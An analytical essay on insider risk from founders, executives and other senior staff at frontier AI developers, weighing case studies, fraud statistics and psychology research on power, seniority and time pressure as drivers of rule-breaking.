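# Insider risk from senior staff with privileged access at AI developers

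## Who counts as a senior insider, and what can one reach?

Insider risk is the danger that people an organisation trusts with access will use that access in ways that cause harm. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have some unusually valuable things to protect. The best known are model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers also have research secrets, safety processes that test their models and limit what they can do, and a procedure for deciding when to release a model.

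The usual safeguard against an insider is another person, such as a manager who approves requests or a security team that reads the logs. That safeguard is weaker when the insider is a founder or executive, because the manager and security team usually work for them.

Definitions of an insider differ. NPSA, the UK government's technical authority for personnel security, used to reserve the word for a person who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. Because people also do damage unintentionally, it widened the term in May 2023 to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses nearly the same wording in *Defining Insider Threats*. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that the new British definition makes everyone an insider. They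 prefer to reserve the word for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

Neither definition works very well for studying leaders. The broad one doesn't single anyone out, and the narrow one requires betrayal, so it excludes an executive who sincerely believes that skipping a test is good for the company. A workable compromise is to define an insider as someone who has authorised access and uses it in a way that harms the organisation or others, intentionally or not. This includes harm to others because the official definitions mostly cover harm to the organisation, so they could miss a release that enriched the company but hurt the public.

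The definition of insider risk is less contested. NPSA and Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) both define it in terms of likelihood and impact. NPSA also counts inaction, which covers a leader who never funds a safety test.

### Technical rights and authority

Privileged access means technical rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as the right to read model weights or to change logs and permissions. An infrastructure lead who administers the machines that store the weights has privileged access. Authority is the organisational power to order, approve, fund, promote or dismiss, and it requires no technical rights. A chief executive with no login to the weight store can still get a copy of the weights if the person with the login takes orders from them.

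A senior insider is an insider whose rank, founder status or standing lets them direct or overrule the people meant to check them. Job title alone doesn't determine who qualifies. A founder who no longer holds an executive post but whose wishes everyone still follows may have more of this power than an eminent scientist with no say over the security team.

Security practice has paid more attention to technical rights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a frontier developer should tell regulators about insiders. The list includes the criteria for access to internal models, the number of people at each level of access, and whether the company logs every interaction. These are sensible requests, but none of the insider indicators on the list covers who can order an exception, that is, permission for a named person or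 case to skip a rule.

Peter Williams, who worked outside the AI industry, held both powers. He rose to general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US and allied governments. He pleaded guilty to stealing eight components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, and he admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

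Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams had "super user" access to the secure network and could view all its activity, logs and data. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that some of its code had leaked, it opened an inquiry. According to the court record in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), Williams's authority extended to overseeing the investigator. The company later dismissed one of his subordinates, who denies taking anything.

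The case is limited evidence of how seniority affects insider risk, because Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022, two and a half years before his promotion to general manager. The promotion can't explain why he started, but it did put him in charge of the people investigating the theft.

### From carelessness to recruitment

Senior staff can cause harm without intending to. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, reportedly uploaded sensitive but unclassified files to a public version of ChatGPT and set off several automated security warnings. According to Hansen's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception*, the agency said that he had permission, with departmental controls in place, and that the use was short-term and limited. Accounts of the dates conflict. One puts his last use in mid-July, but another reports warnings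 as late as the first week of August.

TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* says three officials told reporters that the acting chief had personally requested the exception, while the agency blocked ChatGPT for most staff. If the agency's account is right, he may have broken no rule, but having permission doesn't mean the files were safe.

Rule-bending meant to help the company is harder to document. For example, a research lead might mark a safety test as complete on partial results because a rival is about to launch and she thinks the missing runs won't change anything. She would be acting deliberately and gaining little personally. CISA's categories don't fit her well, because its negligent insiders know the policy but carelessly ignore it, and its intentional insiders act for personal benefit or out of a grievance.

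Collections of past cases are also likely to miss her. Gardner and colleagues draw on more than 3,000 incidents, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, and a test cut short for the good of the firm is unlikely to lead to either. Conduct like this, which puts loyalty to the company above right and wrong, may be the most relevant kind among an AI developer's most senior staff, and it is the least documented.

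Self-interest is much better documented, and Williams is a clear example. His contracts with the broker promised him more than $4 million. Prosecutors say he collected about $1.3 million of it and spent about that much on cars, holidays, jewellery and the deposit on a house in Washington.

Williams approached the buyer, but in cases of recruitment or coercion the outsider makes the first move. For example, criminals may recruit an employee to help them steal a company's designs, a pattern that CISA classes under "collusive threats". Martin and Mercer judge that the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those whom a capable outside party, such as a foreign intelligence service, recruits and directs. They give no figures, but their view makes sense because the outsider brings money, skill and patience that few individuals have. Delaney and colleagues add that even world-class personnel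 security can't remove the danger, and that leading developers admit they can't yet defend against insiders of this kind.

Whistleblowers are a borderline case. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2024) describes a classification that includes them, on the ground that they cause incidental harm for the sake of a social goal. A company's leaders often decide whom to treat as an insider threat, so a leader with something to hide could apply the label to the person reporting them.

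### Who can reach what

Delaney and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to an internal model: running it, fine-tuning it (training it further for some purpose) and reaching its weights. They also want a separate count of staff who can use versions with reduced safety filters, which developers keep for testing. They recommend that developers give these details to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit them. The reasoning is sound, but confidential reporting leaves the public with little idea of how many people hold each kind of access.

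NPSA's *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* offers a method for assessing insider risk by role. The table below roughly applies the same idea to a frontier developer. Because titles and permissions differ between companies, it is based on what each job ordinarily involves. The table uses "safety framework" to mean a developer's published rules on which risks to test for and what must be in place before a model is used or released.

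| Role | Weights and research secrets | Safety processes | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder or chief executive | Often no direct technical rights; can order those who have them | Sets budgets and deadlines; appoints and dismisses the head of safety | Usually has the final say among executives |
| Research lead | Often direct access to the models the team trains; knows the methods | Influences which tests get staff and computing power | Supplies much of the evidence and argues for or against |
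| Head of infrastructure | Administers the systems that hold the weights; may grant permissions | Controls the machines on which tests run | Carries out the launch; little formal say |
| Head of security | Sets access rules, approves exceptions, runs monitoring | Investigates suspected insiders | May object on security grounds |
| Board | Normally no technical access; can demand information | Can oversee the safety framework | Can stop a release or replace the chief executive, if it hears in time |

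Senior insiders with more technical access generally have less influence over the organisation's decisions. The head of infrastructure has the most direct access to the weights but little say in whether a model is released. The chief executive may be unable to open any file in the weight store but has a role in all three columns. Boards outrank everyone but depend on executives for most of their information.

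Decisions made before public release also matter. Developers first use new models inside the company, a step known as internal deployment. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic was using an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A leader can therefore take a serious risk with a model before outsiders know it exists.

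### The fraud triangle

Researchers often use the fraud triangle to explain why some senior staff misuse their access. Ruohonen and Saddiqa describe it in their review of 82 papers on the psychology of insiders. It holds that an offence combines a pressure or motive, an opportunity, and a rationalisation, which is the justification people give themselves. For example, an employee in debt may tell himself that he has bills to pay. People also rationalise minor breaches, such as sharing a password with a colleague, by telling themselves that nobody cares about the rule.

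The fraud triangle combines three suspicions about leaders at AI developers. A launch date or a rival's progress creates pressure. Weak oversight creates opportunity, and seniority increases it because more people will carry out a senior person's requests and fewer will question them. Seniority may also make rationalisation easier, since a founder who helped write a rule can easily believe he knows when it doesn't apply.

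Williams fits the pattern closely. He told the court about burnout, depression and money troubles, and his lawyer said he had sold only the tools he believed "least likely to create harm". Prosecutors disputed the money troubles and blamed any shortage on a taste for luxury. Zero Day reports that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts. His network access, and later his control over the inquiry, gave him the opportunity.

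A cautious investigator might not rely heavily on that fit, because the evidence of pressure and rationalisation comes from a plea for a lighter sentence, and almost anyone seeking one can find some of each to offer a judge. The triangle also doesn't show how many people had the same worries and access but took nothing. Ruohonen and Saddiqa found that the wider literature has little robust theory and is too varied to pool statistically. They also found no readily available public data on insiders whom organisations have caught. The triangle is a decent checklist, but it would take separate evidence to show whether rank, deadlines and weak oversight make rule-breaking more likely.

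### Two requests for the same copy

Suppose a developer keeps its model weights in a secure system that logs every access and requires a second person to approve any sensitive action (two-party authorisation). A junior engineer wants to copy a model to a machine outside that system so that she can track down a fault more quickly. She has no right to export weights, so she asks her manager, who takes the request to the infrastructure team. Someone in security must also approve it. If she tries to make the copy herself, the system blocks her and alerts the security team. Her manager, the infrastructure team and security can each refuse the request, and they risk nothing worse than annoying a colleague.

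Now the founder wants the same copy to show an important partner the next day. He has no export rights either, so he messages the head of infrastructure, who asks the head of security. Both report to the founder, and both say yes. This satisfies the two-approval rule without management override, in which a leader sets aside a control that works as designed for everyone else. The log records that the head of infrastructure made the copy, but it may not include the founder's name. Any alert goes to the security team, whose head has just approved the export.

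The same two people had the formal authority to refuse him, but he sets their pay and can end their employment. Each would also have had to refuse on a day's notice, perhaps without knowing what the other thought. The board could refuse safely, but nobody has a duty to tell it.

The founder may well have a good reason, but the copy is still outside the secure system, where a thief could reach it more easily. The head of infrastructure can't tell whether the reason is sound or careless, or whether someone is forcing the founder to make the request, because the same short message would arrive in each case. The safeguards are stronger if the second approval comes from someone the founder can't dismiss, and if the alert also reaches a person outside his chain of command.

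## Do senior people break rules more often, or do more damage when they do?

Senior people could add to insider risk by breaking rules more often than other staff, or by doing more damage when they do. The two needn't go together. A company whose executives almost never steal could still lose most of its money to one who does. The evidence on damage is fairly good, at least for fraud, but the evidence on frequency is much weaker, and it's easy to confuse figures for the two.

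### Bigger losses and longer schemes

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In each case, someone deliberately misused their employer's resources to enrich themselves.

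| Rank of the perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Time explains part of the gap, since a scheme that runs for longer can take more. But owners and executives went undetected for nearly three times as long as employees, and the median loss they caused was nine and a half times as large. Dividing median loss by median duration gives about $6,000 a month for employees and $21,000 a month for owners and executives. This estimate is crude, because the case with the median loss needn't be the one with the median duration, but it suggests that owners and executives took more each month as well as carrying on for longer.

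Leaders also commit different kinds of fraud. Few warehouse workers, for example, are in a position to falsify a company's financial statements. This type of fraud featured in a fifth of the cases from upper management, compared with 6% of all cases, and was the costliest, with a median loss of $1 million.

Executives also tend to be older and to have served longer than other staff. Median losses rose with length of service, from $50,000 for perpetrators in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years, and perpetrators over 60 caused a median loss of $850,000. ACFE reports losses by rank, age and length of service separately, so its figures don't show how much of the extra damage comes from rank itself.

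An older study of mostly financial firms in the United States found a smaller gap in the same direction. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), from the CERT cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 80 fraud cases from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds. In the 61 of those cases where the files recorded the insider's job, 31 insiders were managers, supervisors, vice-presidents or bank officers, and 30 held no supervisory post.

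The managers' schemes lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 for non-managers. Median damage was $200,106 for managers and $112,188 for non-managers. Average damage differed far more, at about $1.5 million for managers and $288,000 for non-managers, but one enormous case inflates the managers' average.

Cummings and colleagues suggest that managers had better access to information and less supervision. In more than one case, a manager broke the rules by insisting on delivering customers' account statements by hand, which he called good customer service. He did this to hide that he had altered the statements. He had in effect exempted himself from the rule, and his staff had little reason to suspect anything worse than favoritism toward his clients.

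Most of these frauds needed no special technical skill. Only six of the 80 offenders held technical jobs, and in 52 cases the offender used access the organisation had granted at some point. This fits the distinction between authority and privileged access, since a manager with ordinary permissions and obedient staff can do a great deal of harm.

The accountants in the study supervised nobody, yet their schemes lasted 41 months on average, longer than the managers' did. There were only six accountants, so the exact figure means little. But Cummings and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that an accountant was often both the first and the last line of defence for proper accounting. Control over the checks meant to catch misconduct may therefore matter as much as rank. At an AI developer, that would be a reason to worry about whoever maintains the access logs as well as about the chief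 executive.

Both collections contain only discovered frauds. All but one of the 67 insiders in the Secret Service files were found guilty, and Cummings and colleagues warn against generalising from them, partly because victims often don't think a small case is worth prosecuting. This selection could exaggerate the effect of rank. If a company lets an executive resign quietly over a few thousand dollars of false expenses, only the large executive frauds will reach an investigator. It could also hide the effect if the most capable leaders never come under suspicion.

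Even so, the link between seniority and damage is probably real for fraud, because the two studies gathered their cases in different ways and agree on the direction, and the gap is easy to explain. The exact multiple shouldn't be applied to AI developers, because fraud losses build up month by month. When someone steals a complete copy of a model's weights, the whole loss happens at once, however long the theft goes undetected. The extra time senior people have before they are caught would matter more for continuing harm, such as a leader withholding computing power from a safety team for a year.

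### Experiments on power and cheating

Case collections are a poor guide to how often senior people offend, so psychologists have given people a chance to cheat. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) reports five studies with 1,366 participants, which aimed to separate the effect of having power from the effect of having a personality that seeks it. Kim and Guinote called this trait dominance, meaning a forceful and assertive way of dealing with people, and measured it by asking how far participants agreed with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way."

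The table lists the studies in order. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link. The sample sizes don't count participants whom the researchers excluded, mostly for guessing the study's purpose.

| Participants | Measure of dishonesty | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | Reporting die throws that earned raffle tickets | 0.26 | Not measured |
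| 179 employees | Reporting throws of a virtual die with a fixed total | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 141 students, playing manager or assistant | Willingness to excuse cheating | 0.22 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| 178 working adults, recalling a time with or without power | Claiming to have solved impossible puzzles | 0.18 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| 664 adults, 500 of them in work | Own account of breaking Covid-19 rules | 0.14 | 0.09 |

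In the study of employees, participants threw a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for a better-paid follow-up. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, so the 35% who reported 14 or more were lying. People with power, meaning those who supervised others and sat in the middle or upper levels of their organisation, lied somewhat more often.

The Covid-19 study asked members of local Facebook groups whether they had broken lockdown rules in the spring of 2020. People who supervised others at work reported more rule-breaking, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.19). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen supervisor would report more rule-breaking than a randomly chosen non-supervisor about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if power made no difference. The effect is small, the rule-breaking was self-reported, and 86% of the participants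 were women.

In the other two studies that measured power, the researchers assigned it at random. Students who played the manager of an art gallery, with a say over their assistant's reward, were less willing to excuse cheating than the assistants were, but the difference was statistically significant only after Kim and Guinote allowed for personality. Adults who wrote about a time when they had power over someone cheated no more than adults who wrote about a time when someone had power over them.

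These experiments are better tests of whether power itself corrupts, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the powerful participants were different to begin with. But playing a gallery manager for an hour is very different from being a founder for ten years, and the participants who solved puzzles could gain at most 50p.

Kim and Guinote conclude that dominant people seek power and tend to get it, which would explain much of the apparent dishonesty of powerful people. Their main argument is that the link between power and dishonesty in both workplace studies stopped being statistically significant once they controlled for dominance. But the size of the link hardly changed. In the Covid-19 study, the coefficient for power fell only from 0.121 to 0.103, which was enough to move the p-value from 0.035 to 0.073, past the usual threshold of 0.05. The die-throwing study shows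 a similar pattern.

The data support the claim in the paper's title, that dominance predicts dishonesty more consistently than power does, but they don't show that dominance accounts for the effect of power. Knowing whether it does would be useful, because a company can respond to dishonesty that people bring to a senior post by changing whom it promotes, but careful promotion won't be enough if the post itself changes them.

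A larger review by Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples from 95 articles and found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning other people's respect, is associated with less. Senior people often have both, but a famous research lead with no authority over anyone would have mostly status, and an unpopular executive would have mostly power.

Tyler Sabey, of the management department at the W. P. Carey School of Business, led a review of more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants, which the school describes in *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). The review found that people with power felt more positive emotion and acted more boldly. They took more risks and were more aggressive, but they were also more likely to help others and to speak up. Sabey compares power to caffeine, in that it strengthens tendencies people already have.

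Kim and Guinote found only weak evidence of this amplification. In the Covid-19 study, dominance predicted rule-breaking among people with power at work but not among those without it, though the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Sabey's account is plausible. It would mean that seniority makes some people more dangerous and others more useful, and that the average effect is small because these changes offset each other.

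### Weaker evidence: social class and surveys

Research on social class offers weaker evidence that people at the top behave badly than it once seemed to. Piff and colleagues' *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012) reported seven studies, including two in which upper-class drivers were more likely to break traffic laws. Within weeks, the science blogger Neuroskeptic raised the possibility of publication bias in *Rich People May Not Be So Unethical*. Publication bias is the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null results.

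The findings have not replicated well. Jung, Stoop and Vosgerau (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated the two field studies after registering their plans in advance, and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. FORRT's public record of replications, in an entry with the same title as the original paper, lists that failure, another from a set of student projects, and one mixed result. Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, still cites the driving result as evidence that power makes people feel above the rules, although the failed replications had appeared several months earlier.

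Social class is a poor proxy for authority at work. A wealthy engineer may have no authority over colleagues, and a head of security may have grown up poor.

Surveys about workplace security look more relevant. In one, 49% of executives said they had asked to bypass a security measure. In another, 62% of leaders had used AI tools that their company hadn't approved, against 31% of staff. Security vendors ran both surveys, and they have an interest in finding that a company's own leaders are a threat.

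Asking to bypass a control also isn't the same as breaking a rule. If the security team agrees, the executive has an exception, as CISA said its acting director had for ChatGPT. If the team refuses and the executive accepts the answer, the control has worked. The survey on AI tools at least compares ranks, but leaders may be more willing to admit to using them because they have less reason to fear a reprimand. The surveys are a reason to look at executives' requests, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often executives break rules.

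### The base-rate problem

Senior staff can be a minority of offenders and still be more likely than other staff to break rules. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 50 are senior, and over some years it identifies 20 people who broke serious security rules, three of them senior. Senior staff would make up 15% of the identified offenders but only 5% of the workforce.

That comparison doesn't account for how few senior people there are. Three of the 50 senior staff were known offenders (6%), compared with 17 of the other 950 (1.8%), so the rate was more than three times as high among senior staff.

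This count includes only known offenders, and seniority may affect who gets caught. Senior people may be harder to catch, because they can discourage questions or, like Peter Williams at Trenchant, oversee the person investigating. Or they may be easier to catch, if the company investigates them more closely because they have more access. The table shows what the same 20 known offenders would imply under different assumptions.

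| Offenders the company catches | Actual senior offenders | Actual offenders among other staff | Senior rate | Rate for other staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3 of 50 | 17 of 950 | 6% | 1.8% |
| Half of the senior ones, all of the others | 6 of 50 | 17 of 950 | 12% | 1.8% |
| All of the senior ones, half of the others | 3 of 50 | 34 of 950 | 6% | 3.6% |
| All of the senior ones, a quarter of the others | 3 of 50 | 68 of 950 | 6% | 7.2% |

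If the company catches senior offenders half as often, the true gap is nearly sevenfold. If it catches them twice as often, the gap shrinks to less than double, and at four times as often it reverses. In general, the true ratio of the two rates is the observed ratio multiplied by the chance of catching an ordinary offender and divided by the chance of catching a senior one:

true ratio = observed ratio × (detection rate for other staff ÷ detection rate for senior staff)

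The observed ratio here is about 3.4. This overstates the relative risk from senior staff only if the company is better at catching them than at catching their colleagues. Senior staff would actually be safer than their colleagues only if the company were more than 3.4 times better at catching them.

ACFE's figures on duration suggest that leaders are harder to catch, since even those who were eventually caught had gone undetected for nearly two years. But these figures cover only people who were caught, and we would need to know what share never are to judge which assumption is most realistic. An audit that picked people at random from every rank and examined them equally closely would give a better estimate of that share.

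This result could also be luck. If rank made no difference, a company like this one would still have about a 7% chance of finding three or more senior people among its 20 offenders. One more senior offender would raise the rate among senior staff to 8%, and one fewer would lower it to 4%. Most AI developers presumably have far fewer than 20 known cases, so a single company's record is weak evidence of whether senior people break rules more often.

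ACFE's finding that owners and executives committed 16% of frauds has the same problem. In a company of 10,000 people, executives make up far less than 16% of staff, so that share would suggest they commit fraud more often than others. In a firm of 20 people with three owners, it is about what one would expect if rank made no difference. ACFE's cases come from organisations of every size, and examiners don't report how many honest executives worked at each. Similarly, 51% of insiders in the Secret Service files held managerial posts, but we can't tell whether managers were overrepresented without a count of all the managers in those firms.

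Comparisons over time are also difficult. ACFE reports that owners and executives made up 12% of perpetrators in its first study, in 1996, and that managers' share has since risen from 30% to 41%. It describes this as fraudsters moving up the organisation chart. That may be right, but the 1996 study required every certified examiner to submit a case, set no limit on how old the case could be and covered only the United States, so it sampled a different population. The rise in managers' share may also reflect companies having more managers now.

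### The case that senior staff are safer

Senior staff are arguably the people a company should worry about least. By the time someone reaches the top, colleagues have usually watched them work for years, and a board may have commissioned its own checks. Senior staff also have more to lose. A senior researcher who leaks a training method risks a large salary, company shares and a reputation built over decades, while a contractor on a six-month placement may risk only that job.

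Some evidence suggests that senior people don't break rules more often. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted in US courts of crimes involving the unauthorised removal of Defense Department material. Their median age when they began offending was 35. Of the 83, 32 were under 30 and only 11 were 50 or older. Age is an imperfect guide to rank, but someone under 30 is unlikely to hold a senior post. Kim and Guinote's gallery-manager study also suggests that a respected role with clear responsibilities can make people take rules more seriously.

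However, the age figures also have a base-rate problem. The armed forces employ many people in their twenties, so a large number of young offenders may only reflect a large number of young staff. Jaros and colleagues concluded that no demographic profile fits the people who take such material.

Vetting works best against people who arrive with bad intentions or a bad record, and most offenders seem to have neither. ACFE found that 88% of perpetrators had never been charged with fraud. In the Secret Service cases, an average of more than five years passed between hiring and the start of the fraud. NPSA's *Personnel Security* describes insiders who meant no harm when they joined and whose loyalties changed later. Colleagues have had more time to judge the character of long-serving staff, but they may also have stopped checking. If Kim and Guinote are right that dominant people rise faster,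 promotion may select for dominance, the trait that best predicted cheating in their studies.

Having more to lose should deter people who expect to be caught, but it does less to deter a leader who believes nobody will check or who doesn't think of the act as wrongdoing. High pay didn't stop Williams from stealing. Fear of loss could even push a founder to break a rule if the company might otherwise fail.

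The argument from numbers is the strongest of these. In the example above, senior staff offend at more than three times the usual rate, but 17 of the 20 known offenders are not senior, so a security team that watched only senior staff would miss most of its cases.

But counting cases gives the theft of a laptop the same weight as the theft of a company's most valuable secrets. Suppose each senior offender in the example caused ACFE's median loss for owners and executives, and each of the others caused its median loss for employees. The three senior people would cost the company about $1.4 million and the other 17 about $850,000. If half of those 17 were middle managers who each caused ACFE's median loss for managers, the 17 would cost roughly as much as the three senior people. So senior staff, at 5% of the workforce, could plausibly account for half the damage or more.

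Senior staff are also cheaper to check because there are fewer of them. A company that couldn't afford to have an outsider review the access and exceptions of 1,000 people might well be able to afford it for 50.

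## Does time pressure make people break rules?

Frontier developers race each other to release models, and the worry that deadlines push their staff into breaking rules combines three different effects. A person in a hurry might lie for personal gain. They might also skip a security step to finish their work. Or an organisation might slowly come to accept a breach as normal, because each time the work stays on schedule and nothing bad happens.

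Most larger experiments have not found that hurry makes people lie. The evidence on skipped steps is thin and self-reported. The argument about gradual acceptance relies heavily on one famous disaster, but it is probably the most relevant to senior staff.

### Lying for gain in a hurry

In the standard experiment, a participant rolls a die under a paper cup, looks at it in private and reports the number. Higher numbers earn more money. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5 across a large group, so a much higher average means that some people lied.

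Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, added a time limit. In their first experiment, participants rolled a die three times but had to report only the first roll. The extra rolls give people an excuse to lie, since someone who rolls a 2 and then a 5 can tell himself that he did see a 5. If everyone reported the highest of their three rolls, the average would be about 4.96. Some participants had 20 seconds to finish, and the others had no time limit. In the second experiment, the hurried group had eight seconds to report.

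Both times, the hurried group reported higher numbers. Shalvi and his co-authors concluded that people's first impulse is to serve themselves and that they need time to restrain it.

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, objected that participants could decide what to report before rolling. The researchers asked people to report some rolls immediately and others only after shaking the cup again. In the first half of the session, reports were higher after the delay, which suggests that lying takes time. In the second half, there was no difference.

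Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013), in *Honesty requires time*, replied that people who had decided in advance to lie or not would have lied equally with or without a time limit. They added that shaking the cup again isn't the same as having longer to think. They also counted the result in their favour, because participants had lied only before the break and so became more honest with time.

Both sides can cite the same data as support, so the data probably aren't very informative. Foerster and colleagues analysed only 28 people, and each of the original experiments had 72.

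Replications with larger samples have contradicted the original finding. In *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020), Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues repeated the second experiment twice, with 428 and 297 participants, and registered their plans in advance. Time pressure didn't increase cheating in either replication. The results of the first were 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one, and those of the second were nearly 10 times more likely.

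*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, including Shalvi, 2019), a meta-analysis of 73 studies with 12,711 participants, seems to partly support the original claim. Making people rely on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the lie harmed no particular person, for example when the money came out of a research budget. It made no significant difference when the lie harmed another participant.

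The 46% isn't an estimate of the effect of time pressure, because only 14 of the 73 studies used it. Another 30 wore participants out beforehand, a method whose results have since replicated poorly. Some of the time-pressure studies found that hurried people were less dishonest. In one by Valerio Capraro, 43% of hurried participants sent a deceptive message to another player, compared with 56% of those who weren't hurried.

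One explanation is that people in a hurry tend to do whatever is easiest. Falsely reporting a 6 takes no thought, but a lie that has to be worked out is harder to produce in a few seconds than the truth.

*Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test. Its 764 participants were recruited mostly through Chinese universities and averaged about 23 years old. They rolled a virtual die three times on their phones and reported the first roll for up to 6 yuan. The software recorded the true roll, so the researchers could identify who cheated. It never gave a 6 on the first roll, so everyone had something to gain by lying. Half the participants had 13 seconds for the whole task, and half believed that cheating would reduce another player's pay.

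| Who loses if the participant cheats | Share who cheated, 13-second limit | Share who cheated, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another player | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Nobody in particular | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Both groups together | 27% | 25% |

Cheng and colleagues report that the odds of cheating were 17% higher under time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.90). This figure matches the groups in which cheating had no particular victim. Combining all participants gives an odds ratio of about 1.12.

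The cheating rate was 20.4% with no time limit, and the interval is wide enough to be compatible with a rate of about 16% to 33% under time pressure. So the experiment gives no good reason to believe that time pressure has an effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The experiment also didn't put people under much pressure. Participants with no time limit took only 14.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.4 for those with a limit. On a five-point scale of how pressed they felt, the two groups averaged 2.39 and 2.65, respectively.

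Cheng and colleagues did find that time pressure increased cheating among people who said being moral was central to who they were. That would be worrying if it held up, because companies presumably want such people in their most trusted posts. But Cheng's team hadn't preregistered the analysis, the result only just reached statistical significance, and the team advises caution.

Shalvi has since become more cautious. In *The science of honesty*, Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) call the role of self-control in honesty controversial and note that the time-pressure findings have been hard to replicate. They add that most research on honesty tests people who act alone and can't be caught.

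I wouldn't put much weight on any of these experiments, positive or negative, when thinking about an AI developer. They measure what people do in a few seconds for small sums of money, whereas Peter Williams had three years to reflect on his thefts, and the pressure of a launch deadline lasts for weeks.

### Skipping a security step

Skipping a step is a different kind of rule-breaking, because the person usually gains only time. For example, a researcher who needs results by morning might leave a copy of a model on a shared machine because moving it to secure storage would take two hours.

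*Working conditions and cybersecurity* (Gerdenitsch and Wurhofer, 2023) reports a survey of 214 employees of four municipalities in Spain, Portugal and Italy. Employees rated how much they knew about security, how often they were pressed for time, and how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I use the correct cybersecurity procedures for carrying out my job."

People who knew more about security generally said they complied more, but the link was weaker among staff under more time pressure. Under very little pressure, each extra point on the five-point knowledge scale went with 0.64 points more compliance. The figure was 0.34 under medium pressure and 0.03 under very high pressure.

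In the survey, time pressure had almost no direct relationship with compliance. The correlation was 0.10, slightly in the direction of busier staff complying more, and it wasn't statistically significant, so the survey doesn't show that busy people break more rules. It does suggest that when people are very short of time, knowing the rules makes little difference to whether they say they follow them.

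More training may not do much for a team rushing to launch. Gerdenitsch and Wurhofer suggest that staff practise secure behaviour until it becomes a habit, since people under pressure tend to fall back on habits. A developer could also make the secure way to do a task the quickest, so that hurried researchers wouldn't save time by avoiding it.

The survey can't show whether time pressure causes people to break rules, because everyone answered only once, and people may not have reported their own compliance honestly or accurately. It also didn't examine rank, though Gerdenitsch and Wurhofer recommend that later studies look at leadership responsibilities and position. Research on compliance with security policies is extensive but its findings are inconsistent, so one survey of town-hall staff can't settle much.

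### Getting used to a breach

The best-known account of how organisations come to accept danger concerns the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers conferred in private and then withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

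In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed the rules. She had at first suspected something like the obvious explanation, that they knowingly took a forbidden risk under pressure from the schedule.

According to Vaughan, the trouble began years earlier. The design didn't allow for hot gas damaging the O-rings, but engineers found such damage on a booster recovered after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers and managers explained it and widened the range they would accept. They recorded these decisions and took them through the official reviews. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

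In her account, time pressure mainly shaped what everyone thought was reasonable, rather than tempting someone to cheat on the night before the launch. Flights went ahead unless someone could show with data that they were dangerous, and the engineers had little data on how O-rings behaved in the cold.

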